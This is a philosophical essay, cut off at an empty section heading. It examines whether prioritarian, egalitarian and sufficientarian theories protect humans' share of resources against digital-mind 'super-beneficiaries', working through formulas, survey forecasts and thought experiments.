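# Do prioritarian and egalitarian theories resist the replacement of humans by super-beneficiaries?

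## What are super-beneficiaries, and what would replacement by them mean?

Super-beneficiaries are beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The most likely candidates are digital minds, which would run on computers, though nobody has shown that a computer system can have a life that goes well or badly for it. If such minds are possible, they raise a problem for moral theories on which the amount of well-being in the world matters. The energy and land that keep one person alive might produce far more well-being if used for a data centre. A theory that ranks outcomes by total well-being would then seem to favour a future without humans.

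Philosophers have mostly raised this problem as an objection to utilitarianism. Other theories also value well-being, but they consider how it is distributed. Some give extra weight to the badly off, some count inequality as bad, and some give priority to making sure everyone has enough. Since humans would be worse off than super-beneficiaries, these theories seem to favor protecting them. Whether they do depends on how many minds exist and how well off each one is, a distinction that was already central to an older argument about "utility monsters".

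### The utility monster and the crowd

Nozick (1974) introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being. A utility monster gets "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Each time someone gives the monster a meal, total well-being rises. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require everyone to give it everything, which Nozick considered unacceptable.

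Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that nobody can imagine the utility monster. In his version of the example, several billion people live on starvation rations while one being holds all the remaining resources. A small fraction of those resources would relieve billions from misery, so if total well-being is still greatest when the monster keeps everything, its life must be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know. Parfit compared this gap to the one between the best human lives and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. Because we cannot imagine the monster's life, our horror at the example is weak evidence against utilitarianism. A utilitarian might even say that, faced with such a god-like being, we would begin to doubt our right to equality with it.

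Parfit described an outcome, Z, in which an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) described these lives as containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes". With enough of these people, their combined well-being exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives, so a theory that ranks outcomes only by total well-being implies that Z is better. Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. He also called Z "another Utility Monster", one whose extra well-being comes from the number of lives rather than their quality. This monster is easy to imagine, because we can picture one drab life and then suppose that there are very many.

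Parfit was inconsistent about how much his reply to Nozick shows. In the book he allowed that even a case that would break the laws of nature can partially test a moral principle. In the essay he wrote that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine. The book's more cautious position is probably right for digital minds, because they don't need the monster's extreme level of wellbeing. Nozick's monster had to outweigh billions of people by itself. If there are as many digital minds as humans, and each needs the same resources as a human, then lives twice as good as ours are enough for the total to favor the digital minds.

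### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom, who found the earlier term "utility monster" pejorative, introduced "super-beneficiary" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They define it as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish it from a being of higher moral status, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger than ours.

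The idea of selecting minds for efficiency is not new. Parfit quotes a writer named Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. An engineer picks the most efficient boilers, and Mackay held that justice likewise requires picking the beings that best convert resources into happiness. Parfit remarked that one could call this a grotesque distortion of morality. If digital minds are created, someone might actually have to make this choice.

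Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could come to have exceptionally strong claims on resources. These fall into three kinds: more minds, minds that need fewer resources, and better lives for each mind.

Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans because anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. Their population could grow as much in a few years as a human population would in centuries. Shulman and Bostrom add that economic pressure might lead owners to frequently delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same machines. Many of these minds would then have short lives.

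Digital minds could need fewer resources than humans to live well. They could take less to sustain, since they need no food, housing or medicine. In a hypothetical case from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Their preferences could also be easier to satisfy. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants only for a certain red button to be pressed at least once, or for there to be at least fourteen stars.

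Most of the routes lead to better lives per mind:

- **Subjective speed.** Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Running a mind at twice the speed takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. What speed does is let a single mind go on benefiting from extra resources long after a human would have had enough.
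- **Hedonic skew.** Hunger, libido, boredom and tolerance all ration human pleasure. An engineered mind could spend far more of its time in the pleasant part of the range.
- **Hedonic range.** It might also feel pleasures outside the human range altogether. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much, so evolution had more cause to produce extreme pain than extreme pleasure. An engineer could correct the imbalance.
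- **Preference strength.** A mind might want things more strongly than any human does. This is the shakiest of the nine. Standard utility theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences, and so provides no common scale for two different minds.
- **Objective goods.** On some theories knowledge, friendship, virtue and achievement make a life go well whatever the subject feels about them. A digital mind could have more of each.

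The ninth route is mind scale. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, the most efficient use of resources is a huge number of tiny minds, whereas if it grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the optimum were exactly human size.

Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts several items on this list. He argues that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep than humans, beyond mentioning falling hardware prices. He adds that a mind that never tires of one pleasure may never move on to anything else, which is a defect if a good life needs a balance of goods. He also doubts that one mind's most intense pleasure could exceed another's. These worries are reasonable, but they apply to different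 routes, and Shulman and Bostrom's case rests on there being many. The route through faster thinking, for instance, doesn't require pleasures more intense than ours.

### One mind or many?

Mathers's main objection is that the first route on the list, that digital minds will be numerous, doesn't fit the definition of a super-beneficiary, which is about how well an individual converts resources into its own well-being. Having many digital minds is not evidence that any one of them is more efficient than a human, or even that they are more efficient as a group, because a large population can produce more well-being than a small one simply by using more resources. Mathers allows that this may only be a misplaced subsection.

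A digital mind is a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human from each unit of resources. One such mind might have a life exactly as good as a good human life but use a tenth of the resources. Another might use as many resources as a human and have a life a hundred times as good. Being quick to copy is not enough to make a mind fit either description. The difference between the two minds matters for theories that give extra weight to the worse-off. These theories give little reason to favour the second mind over a human when both could benefit. But they don't discount benefits to the first mind, or to ten like it, because each is no better off than a human with a good life.

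### Sharing the world and choosing who will exist

Shulman and Bostrom put two questions separately: how to respond if super-beneficiaries are already here, and how to view the prospect of creating them.

In the sharing case, humans and super-beneficiaries both exist and must divide resources. For example, a government might pay everyone a basic income. If digital minds multiply and each receives an equal stipend, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead allocates money by how much benefit it buys, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Mathers points out that stipends need not be equal to be fair, since many countries pay disabled people extra for their greater needs and few people call this discrimination. This answers the worry about equal payments but leaves open whether the human's day matters more than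 the digital mind's year.

In the creation case, the choice determines which minds will exist. A society could have slightly fewer children in each generation and run digital minds on the resources those children would have used. After some centuries there would be no humans left, but the replacement would have no victim, because everyone who was ever alive would have lived a full life.

The two cases interact. Shulman and Bostrom report an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that we have reason not to create super-beneficiaries because, once they existed, their claims on scarce resources would dominate ours. Someone could accept that argument and still think that a world with super-beneficiaries would be better than one without them.

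Killing is a separate issue from both. A right not to be killed limits how anyone may bring about an outcome, but doesn't settle which outcome is better. Nozick asked whether a utilitarian could object to killing a person if the killer immediately substituted someone who would be just as happy for the remaining years. Total well-being would not fall and, he added, its distribution would not change. The distribution does change if one counts whole lives, because two short lives replace one long one, but this is hardly what is wrong with murder. A case that involves killing mostly tests what a theory implies about rights. Super-beneficiaries pose a problem even without killing. Shulman and Bostrom observe that even if nobody violates a moral prohibition, such beings could still have the stronger claim to public aid and natural resources.

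Some philosophers reject the case for creating super-beneficiaries at the outset. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, it is no loss if a possible super-beneficiary or a possible human never exists. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would leave us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, since our policies also affect which people will be born. Mathers replies that they conflate two claims. The climate example counts against the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, but it does not refute the more modest claim that adding happy people is neutral. Mathers is right about the logic, so the modest claim remains available. It does little to help humans, though, because if new happy lives are neutral, a future full of humans has no advantage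 over one full of digital minds.

### Four ways of ranking outcomes

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. To compare the main axiologies, we can assign a good human life a lifetime welfare of 100 and a super-beneficiary's life 10,000, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

According to total utilitarianism, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being, no matter whose well-being it is or how many lives it is spread over.

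According to prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, which depends on the recipient's own level of well-being and not on how anyone else is doing. Prioritarians express this with a weighting function, g, which converts well-being into moral value and always rises, but more and more slowly. The standard example is the square root. A human at 100 then contributes 10 to the total value and a super-beneficiary at 10,000 contributes 100, so a life a hundred times as good has only ten times the value. Raising the human by 21 points, to 121, adds 1 to the total, while giving the same 21 points to the super-beneficiary adds only about 0.1. Total prioritarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of these weighted amounts.

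Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some are worse off than others. According to Parfit's Principle of Equality, in the 1986 essay, an outcome is better if there is less inequality between different people. The levels of others therefore matter, and if a human at 100 lives only among humans at 100, there is no inequality for an egalitarian to regret. Egalitarians usually care about well-being too, since a world in which everyone is equally miserable is perfectly equal.

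Sufficientarians hold that it matters most that individuals have enough, so lifting someone to that threshold takes precedence over benefiting those already above it. The theory depends heavily on where the threshold lies and on what, if anything, still matters beyond it.

### The utilitarian baseline

Suppose that the resources that support one human with a welfare of 100 could support ten digital minds with a welfare of 10,000 each. Replacing the human with the ten minds raises total welfare from 100 to 100,000. Each further replacement adds the same amount, until no humans are left. For the case where humans and super-beneficiaries share the world, Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian view would have us transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful to them. They do not recommend this, and propose a compromise that reserves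 0.01 per cent of resources for humans.

The thousandfold gain is the product of two factors: ten times as many minds, and lives a hundred times as good. Only the product matters to a total utilitarian, so a thousand digital minds with ordinary human-level lives of 100 would be exactly as good a replacement, because their total well-being would also be 100,000. Mathers's distinction between one mind and many therefore makes no difference to the utilitarian verdict, but it can matter a great deal in theories that take the distribution of well-being into account.

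This arithmetic now appears in public debate as well as academic philosophy. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, warns that total utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. Its evidence about their motives is thin, and much of it consists of personal ties between company staff and one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But the commentary largely agrees with Shulman and Bostrom about what total utilitarianism implies.

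### How likely are such minds, and how many might there be?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital-minds researchers, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, that someone will ever create one at 73 per cent, and that someone will do so by 2040 at 40 per cent.

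The respondents were doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after that mind's creation, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. Sceptics saw little commercial reason to build such a mind when many smaller systems would be cheaper and more useful. Some doubted that "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything. Others answered that faster hardware could reach that capacity with experiences of ordinary intensity, and that even a few such minds might account for nearly all welfare.

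The median forecast from the same people, on the same assumption, was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and of a trillion within ten. The mean forecasts were far longer because a minority expected growth to take centuries. About a fifth thought that the welfare of digital minds would be negative on balance, in which case digital minds would not be beneficiaries.

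These figures deserve only modest trust. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. The threshold of 1,000 is also high. It excludes a mind a hundred times as well off as a human, and any mind whose only advantage is that it needs few resources. Still, the forecasts suggest that a large population of digital minds is more likely than a utility monster.

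Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there could be. In one, he adds up likely uses, such as virtual friends, tutors and household robots. In the other, he starts from the growth in AI chips and estimates what share of them might run digital minds. Together, the methods suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand for person-like machines to be more of a limit than computing power.

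Shiller counts systems that show enough outward signs of a mind, including stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and he leaves open whether they feel anything. A large count does not imply a large amount of life, because he expects the most numerous kinds to lack robust, continuous lives. He estimates, for example, that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week.

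## If super-beneficiaries already exist, does priority for the worse-off protect humans' share?

If super-beneficiaries already live alongside humans and resources are scarce, total utilitarians would give the super-beneficiaries everything, whereas prioritarians think humans have an extra claim because they are worse off. The strength of that claim depends on how steeply the moral weight of a benefit falls as the recipient's life gets better. Humanity's total share also depends on how many digital minds there are.

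### Equal transfers and leaky ones

Prioritarians, unlike utilitarians, accept the Pigou-Dalton principle. As Adler (2013) formulates it in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, a transfer from someone with more to someone with less is an improvement as long as the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, the giver does not end up with less than the recipient, and nobody else's holdings change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the example of four people with well-being levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving 3 points from the first to the second produces 7, 5, 25 and 5. A prioritarian prefers the second distribution, but a utilitarian is indifferent because the total is 42 either way.

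One defence of the Pigou-Dalton principle starts from the idea that each person has a claim to the outcome in which she is better off. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer both people have the same amount at stake, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of her claim, the worse-off person must have the stronger claim. A utilitarian can deny that the level affects the claim's strength. A rival principle, Difference Comparison, settles any conflict between two people in favour of whoever stands to gain more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who ranks outcomes by well-being and accepts this principle must be a utilitarian.

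The Pigou-Dalton principle does little to protect humans' share against super-beneficiaries, because it covers only transfers in which the worse-off party gains as much well-being as the better-off party loses. If a digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being as a human from each unit of resources, moving one unit to a human destroys 1,000 points of well-being and creates one. Stroppa observes in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that someone could satisfy the principle while using priority only to break ties, though he thinks such a person would be a prioritarian in name only. Real prioritarians accept some loss of total well-being to benefit the worse-off.

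The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined a parent choosing where to live with two children. The healthy child would flourish in a suburb, while the other has a serious condition and would get treatment in a city. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, retell the case with Parfit's later numbers. The healthy child would have a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child would have 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but a prioritarian may still choose the city, because raising the ill child from 9 to 10 can matter more than raising the healthy child from 20 to 25.

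It can matter more, depending on the weighting function g. With the square root, the city scores 7.63 and the suburb 8, so the suburb is still better. The suburb is also better under the logarithm, which flattens faster. A prioritarian would need a function that curves considerably more than either to prefer the city on Parfit's numbers.

### The best division between one human and one digital mind

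How much more a gain to the worse-off counts can be calculated with what economists call Atkinson functions, which have a single adjustable parameter, γ (gamma). A small gain to someone at level w has a weight of w to the power −γ, and a higher γ means the function bends more strongly. Utilitarianism has γ = 0, the square root has γ = 1/2, and the logarithm has γ = 1. A small gain to one person then counts K^γ times as much as the same gain to someone K times better off (Adler and Treich 2015, *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*). If γ is 2, a small gain to a human counts 100 times as much as an equal gain to a mind ten times better off. The city becomes the better choice for Nagel's family once γ reaches about 1.9.

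Now let a human with h units of resources have a well-being of h, and let a digital mind with d units have a well-being of k × d, where k is its advantage in efficiency. At the best division, moving a little more in either direction brings no improvement. The next unit would produce one point for the human or k points for the digital mind, so the two uses are equally good when the human's point has k times the weight. That happens when K^γ = k, which means that the digital mind is k^(1/γ) times as well off as the human. Because it gets k times as much from each unit, it needs only k^(1/γ) ÷ k times the human's resources to reach that level. Turning the fraction over gives the human's share relative to the digital mind's:

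h ÷ d = k^((γ − 1)/γ)

Adler and Treich derive a rule with the same structure for climate policy, which must divide consumption between a poorer present and a richer future. Each unit that people invest instead of consuming today yields 1 + r units later. If well-being is proportional to consumption, 1 + r takes the place of k.

With the square root and k = 1,000, the human gets a thousandth of the resources the digital mind gets. The digital mind's efficiency has two opposing effects. Each unit of resources produces more well-being for it, but because it is better off, further gains to it count for less. When γ is below 1, the first effect is stronger and the digital mind gets more resources. At γ = 1, the effects cancel and the two get equal resources, whatever k is. The human gets the larger share only when γ is above 1, with about 32 times as much at γ = 2. As γ grows without limit, the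 ratio approaches 1,000, the ratio that makes the two equally well off.

### What the numbers do

Prioritarians judge each benefit by the recipient's own level of well-being, so the thousandth digital mind has the same claim as the first. The ratio of a human's share to a digital mind's therefore stays fixed as the digital population grows, but humanity's total share shrinks. If r is that ratio and there are n digital minds for every human, humans together get r ÷ (r + n) of all resources.

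| Strength of priority | Human's resources relative to one digital mind's | Digital mind's well-being relative to a human's | Humanity's total share with 1,000 digital minds per human | Humanity's total share with 1,000,000 per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 times | one millionth | one billionth |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | equal | 1,000 times | 0.1% | one millionth |
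| γ = 2 | 32 times | 32 times | 3% | 0.003% |
| Approaching absolute priority | 1,000 times | equal | 50% | 0.1% |

Even near-absolute priority for the worse-off only slows the decline in humans' share. It provides a substantial guarantee that no human is much worse off than a digital mind, but it sets no minimum for what humanity as a whole receives.

Humans could have a tiny share of resources without being poor. Shulman and Bostrom think that 0.01 per cent of resources could give humans more than 90 per cent of what they would want from having everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. Humans would get that share with ten digital minds per human under the square root, about 10,000 under the logarithm, and about 316,000 under γ = 2. So if wealth grows faster than the digital population, each human could live better than today on a very small fraction of the total.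 But Shulman and Bostrom also describe how humans could become poor. If owners keep producing digital minds for as long as each one earns more than it costs, wages could fall towards the price of keeping a machine running, which would be too little to feed a human.

### Diminishing returns and the cost of staying alive

The formula assumes that well-being rises in proportion to resources for both humans and digital minds. This is plainly false for humans, since a second house adds less well-being than the first. Suppose instead that quadrupling resources only doubles well-being for both, and that a digital mind still gets 1,000 times as much well-being as a human from the same resources. Under the square root, each human's share then rises from a thousandth to a hundredth of each digital mind's. Under γ = 2, it rises from 32 times to 100 times each digital mind's. Under the logarithm, the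 shares remain equal.

Digital minds may not face the same diminishing returns, though, because they can keep gaining by running faster. If only humans have diminishing returns, the effect of a richer world on their share again depends on γ. Their share rises if γ is above 1, because they fall so far behind that their gains get more and more weight, and shrinks if γ is below 1, because extra resources do so little for them.

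The formula also leaves out the minimum that humans need to survive. Suppose that a human's well-being depends on what she has beyond this minimum, and that her lifetime well-being is zero if she lacks it. When γ is 1 or more, a life at zero counts as infinitely bad, so everyone's subsistence comes first and the formula divides only what remains. If the world has 100 times what humans need for subsistence, they first receive 1 per cent of its resources. With 1,000 digital minds per human, humans' total share becomes about 1.1 per cent under the logarithm and 4 per cent under γ = 2. More importantly, their share no longer falls towards zero as digital minds multiply, provided that those minds need no resources to stay alive.

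With the square root, the subsistence minimum can work against humans. A life at zero well-being then contributes nothing, rather than counting as a catastrophe, and the resources that bring a human up to subsistence produce no well-being. Keeping her alive is worthwhile only if the best division would give her at least as much again on top of subsistence. Since that surplus is a thousandth of a digital mind's resources, every digital mind would have to have at least 1,000 times what a human needs for subsistence before the square root justified supporting a single human.

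The protection at higher values of γ depends partly on where zero is set. Adler and Treich call zero a point of absolute priority in this family of functions, and suggest placing it at or below subsistence. Moving it changes the ratios between well-being levels, which determine how much priority the worse-off get. If a human is at 100 and a super-beneficiary at 10,000, a small gain to the human counts 10,000 times as much under γ = 2 as the same gain to the super-beneficiary. If the zero point is lowered by 100, the same two lives score 200 and 10,100, and the human's gain counts only about 2,550 times as much. A prioritarian who wants to protect humans therefore has to defend a zero point as well as a value of γ.

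### The basic income

Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income example can be put in numbers. Suppose a government could pay every human five times what she needs to survive. Digital minds then arrive, each costing 1/120 as much to keep as a human, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. If everyone receives an equal stipend, four digital minds per human reduce it to human subsistence. With 400 per human, the humans starve because the stipend covers only about an eightieth of what each needs, though it is still one and a half times what a digital mind needs.

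Under the logarithm, an equal stipend is best when nobody has subsistence costs. When there are such costs, a prioritarian with γ of 1 or more would pay unequal amounts. Supporting every human and all 400 digital minds takes 4.33 of the five units available per human, and the rest can be distributed according to the formula. Nobody has to starve, and humans receive larger payments because their costs are greater, which requires no special privilege for the species.

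The alternative was to allocate the money by how much benefit it buys, which puts a digital mind's year of life before a human's day. A prioritarian would also consider how well off each is. If a day of life is worth the same to each, and the human has a lifetime well-being of 100 and the digital mind 10,000, the human's day counts for ten digital days under the square root and 100 under the logarithm, both well short of 365. Under γ = 2 it counts for 10,000, far more than the digital mind's year. The human gets priority once γ passes about 1.3, though the weighting favors the digital mind instead if it has a short life and a low lifetime well-being.

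Priority for the worse-off stops protecting humans when there is no longer enough to keep everyone alive, which in this example happens at 480 digital minds per human. The government then has to leave someone at zero, and the upkeep of one human would pay for 120 digital minds. All of them would be equally badly off without support, so none has priority and the choice depends on how many can be kept alive. This favors the digital minds because they cost less to support, regardless of how happy they are. Even leximin, the rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off, favors them here. It compares the worst-off in each outcome, then the second worst-off, and so on, so it prefers leaving one human at zero to leaving 120 digital minds there.

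If humans' share shrinks because there are too many super-beneficiaries, the obvious remedy is to limit their number. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that restrictions on how digital minds reproduce would violate reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans. But they imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely respond with limits, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing a fixed number of permits. This seems right, and limiting the reproduction of digital minds would probably protect humans more reliably than any choice of γ. However, it gives no guidance on how to share with the minds that already exist.

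### How much priority is reasonable?

Humans' share ranges from a millionth to a half depending on γ, so whether priority for the worse-off protects that share depends on which value of γ is correct. Prioritarianism does not specify that value. Adler and Norheim present this as an advantage, because the theorist can choose any degree of priority between the near-indifference of utilitarians and the near-absolutism of leximin. Parfit wrote that "we must simply use our judgement".

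Adler and Treich argue for the Atkinson family, but not for any particular member of it. Multiplying every well-being number by the same constant only changes the units, like switching from metres to centimetres, so it should not change how outcomes are ranked. Among prioritarian functions, only the Atkinson family guarantees this. To choose γ, they point to thought experiments and surveys of people's aversion to inequality. They warn against inferring γ from attitudes to financial risk, because a person's caution with her own money reflects her preferences about her own life, not what she owes to others.

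Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, argues that exponential functions capture prioritarian intuitions better than this family does, and uses empirical findings to calibrate them. With an exponential function, the weight of a benefit falls by a fixed fraction for each point of well-being. Suppose that the weight halves with every 100 points. Ten halvings reduce it about a thousandfold, so if the world is rich enough for digital minds with k = 1,000 to pass 1,000 points, the best division keeps them about 1,000 points ahead of humans, however much richer the world becomes. In a very rich world this gap is trivial, and humans do almost as well as digital minds. In a world too poor for the digital minds to reach 1,000 points, humans get nothing. Whether humans should get anything can therefore depend on which prioritarian function is used.

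Relying on judgement has a further problem. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) show in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that modest judgements about small differences commit a prioritarian to extreme judgements about large ones. Suppose two people are equally well off, and we would refuse to make one of them 1 per cent better off if it made the other 0.95 per cent worse off. This seems reasonable, since almost nothing is lost by refusing, but within the Atkinson family it requires a γ of a little over 5. Anyone who accepts that value must also refuse to make half of an equally well-off population 20 per cent worse off, no matter how much the other half would gain.

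A prioritarian can answer that our intuitions about percentages of well-being are unreliable. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that prioritarians have only judgement to rely on, so if it fails here they have no basis for choosing any particular degree of priority. This reply is stronger for super-beneficiaries than for people, because our sense of how much to favour the worse-off comes from comparing human lives, and the formula applies it to lives that may be hundreds of times better. Nagel's family suggests a γ of about 1.9, which would give a human about 25 times the resources of a digital mind. But an intuition about two children whose levels differ by a factor of two or three is weak support for so large a ratio.

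### The price of strong priority

If a prioritarian nevertheless gives humans strong priority, the worry is that small gains to humans could justify the loss of any amount of well-being elsewhere. Stroppa calls this implication the Trade-off Condition. Under this condition, for any benefit to a person and any multiple of that benefit, however large, there is some higher level of well-being at which giving someone the larger benefit would be less valuable than giving the first person the smaller one.

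He derives it from a seemingly harmless commitment. Prioritarians should accept that, at every level of well-being, a benefit to one person can matter more than a benefit 1 per cent larger to somebody sufficiently better off. The same reasoning applies between that better-off person and a third who is better off still, so the first person's benefit also outweighs one about 2 per cent larger to the third. After some 700 steps the outweighed benefit is 1,000 times as large as the original, and the sequence can continue without limit. To avoid the conclusion, prioritarians would have to let priority fade to nothing at high levels of well-being, which are the levels super-beneficiaries would have.

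The strong priority that humans need also caps the moral value of a single life. When γ is above 1, that value approaches an upper limit but never reaches it. With γ = 2, raising the human at 100 by two points is therefore better than any improvement to the life of the super-beneficiary at 10,000, including one that makes it a million times better. Stroppa calls this stronger result the Absolute Priority Condition. Under this condition, one fixed level of well-being is high enough that any further gain, however large, counts for less than the worse-off person's gain. The Trade-off Condition is weaker because the level may have to rise with the size of the better-off person's gain.

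Stroppa finds the Trade-off Condition "troubling" and says that it would not attract him to a theory. He accepts it because he sees no other way to give the worse-off more than trivial priority. To make the stronger condition seem less strange, he asks whether we really need to know how much Scrooge McDuck could gain from the same resources when we decide whether to give a hungry child a meal.

The reply is fair, but it will persuade only those who are already sure that priority is more than a tie-breaker. A utilitarian can treat the conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise. Nebel and Stefánsson respond to their own results differently. They would rather keep the modest judgements about small differences, and they conclude that if priority for the worse-off is justified at all, prioritarianism is the wrong account of it. The comparison with Scrooge McDuck is also appealing because it involves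 hunger. A human at 100 already has a good life, and it is much less obvious that two more points for her should outweigh everything that could happen to another mind. Prioritarians can avoid the Absolute Priority Condition within the Atkinson family by keeping γ at 1 or below. But then, subsistence aside, a human gets no more than an equal share per head, and humanity's total share still shrinks towards zero as digital minds multiply.

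## Which digital minds would count as worse off than humans?

In the cases considered so far, priority for the worse-off has helped humans because they had less well-being than the digital minds. But prioritarians do not favour humans as such, and digital minds may not all have better lives than ours. A company might run a mind for an afternoon and then delete it, or build millions of minds too simple to enjoy very much. If those minds are worse off than humans, priority for the worse-off favours them over us. Whether they are worse off depends partly on the facts about their lives and partly on how a prioritarian measures well-being.

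### Whole lives and single moments

Most prioritarians judge how badly off someone is by their whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines prioritarianism this way, applying the weighting function g to one number for each whole life. *Priority and Time* (McKerlie 1997) compares this lifetime view with a time-specific view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is during the period when she receives it. Among humans, the two views differ when somebody with a good life has a bad year, and they could differ much more for digital minds.

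Suppose a human lives for 80 years and gains 1.25 points of well-being a year, for a lifetime total of 100. A digital mind gains 100 points a year, but its owner deletes it after a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days, so its lifetime total is 1. On the lifetime view, the digital mind is far worse off, and a small gain to it counts 10 times as much as the same gain to the human under the square root, and 100 times as much under the logarithm. On the time-specific view, the human is worse off at every moment of her life than the digital mind is at any moment of its own. A small gain to her then counts about 9 times as much as the same gain to the digital mind under the square root, and 80 times as much under the logarithm.

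Running the digital mind for another hundredth of a year would double its total lifetime welfare. For a total utilitarian, this is worth less than ten extra months of the human's life. On the lifetime view, it is worth nearly seven extra years of her life if we take the square root of lifetime welfare, and 80 extra years if we take the logarithm.

Digital minds could realistically have short lives if owners keep replacing outdated minds with newer ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the deleted minds would be psychologically mature and able to live for a long time, but would have little chance of doing so unless somebody paid for it. If dying young is a great deprivation for a being that could have lived long, or is unfair when others do live long, such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources that extend their lives. Shulman and Bostrom add that if death is bad in itself,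 and not only because of the life it cuts off, rapid turnover is also worse because it causes more deaths per year lived.

The years in this example are subjective years, which measure how much life a mind experiences rather than how long its computer runs. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain would live its hundredth of a year in about five minutes. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective time is the right measure of what someone gains from a longer life. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later add, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. This seems right, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through 80 subjective years in about 29 days, and it would be odd to consider it badly off for dying after four weeks.

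The time-specific view also needs to measure time subjectively. If a prioritarian measured well-being per calendar second, an owner could turn a contented mind into one of the worst-off in the world just by moving it to slower hardware, although the mind would notice no difference. Differences in speed are a bigger problem for egalitarians who compare how people fare at particular times. Kappel (1997) reports in *Equality, Priority, and Time* that critics object that two lives can be equally good as wholes while being very unequal at any given time. An egalitarian who acts on this objection has to decide which part of one life to compare with which part of another, and this is hard if one mind lives through a thousand subjective years while another lives through one. McKerlie points out that prioritarians can skip this step, because priority depends only on how good each life is during the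 period in question.

Both views have awkward implications. Suppose the digital mind feels mild discomfort during its three pleasant days while the human is in agony. On the lifetime view, under the square-root function, each point of relief counts ten times as much for the digital mind as for the human, because the human's life is so much better overall. McKerlie discusses a narrower kind of priority that avoids this. It gives extra weight to relieving intense suffering, whoever is suffering, but not to other benefits for the same person. This would protect a human in agony, but not a contented human whose resources a digital mind could use better.

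The time-specific view can count against waiting for a larger benefit. Suppose a mind can have 25 points in each of two years, or nothing in the first year and 64 in the second. Waiting is better for the mind, by 64 points to 50, and affects nobody else. But if we take the square root of each year's points and add the results, waiting scores 8 and not waiting scores 10. The view therefore ranks the outcome with the worse life as better, which is a serious defect in a theory about benefits to individuals.

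McKerlie also describes a way to merge the two views, in which a prioritarian first weights each benefit by how well off its recipient is at the time, then adds up the weighted benefits within each life and gives priority to the lives with the lowest totals. In this example, the digital mind still comes first. With the square root at both stages, the human's life contains about 89 units of weighted value and the digital mind's contains 0.1, so the digital mind is even further behind than it was before weighting. Each point of well-being counts about 3.3 times as much for the digital mind as for the human. To put the human first, a prioritarian would have to rely mostly on the time-specific view. Even that view favors her only over minds that are happier than she is from moment to moment, so a digital worker whose life is both short and drab would come before her on both views.

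### One person or a hundred?

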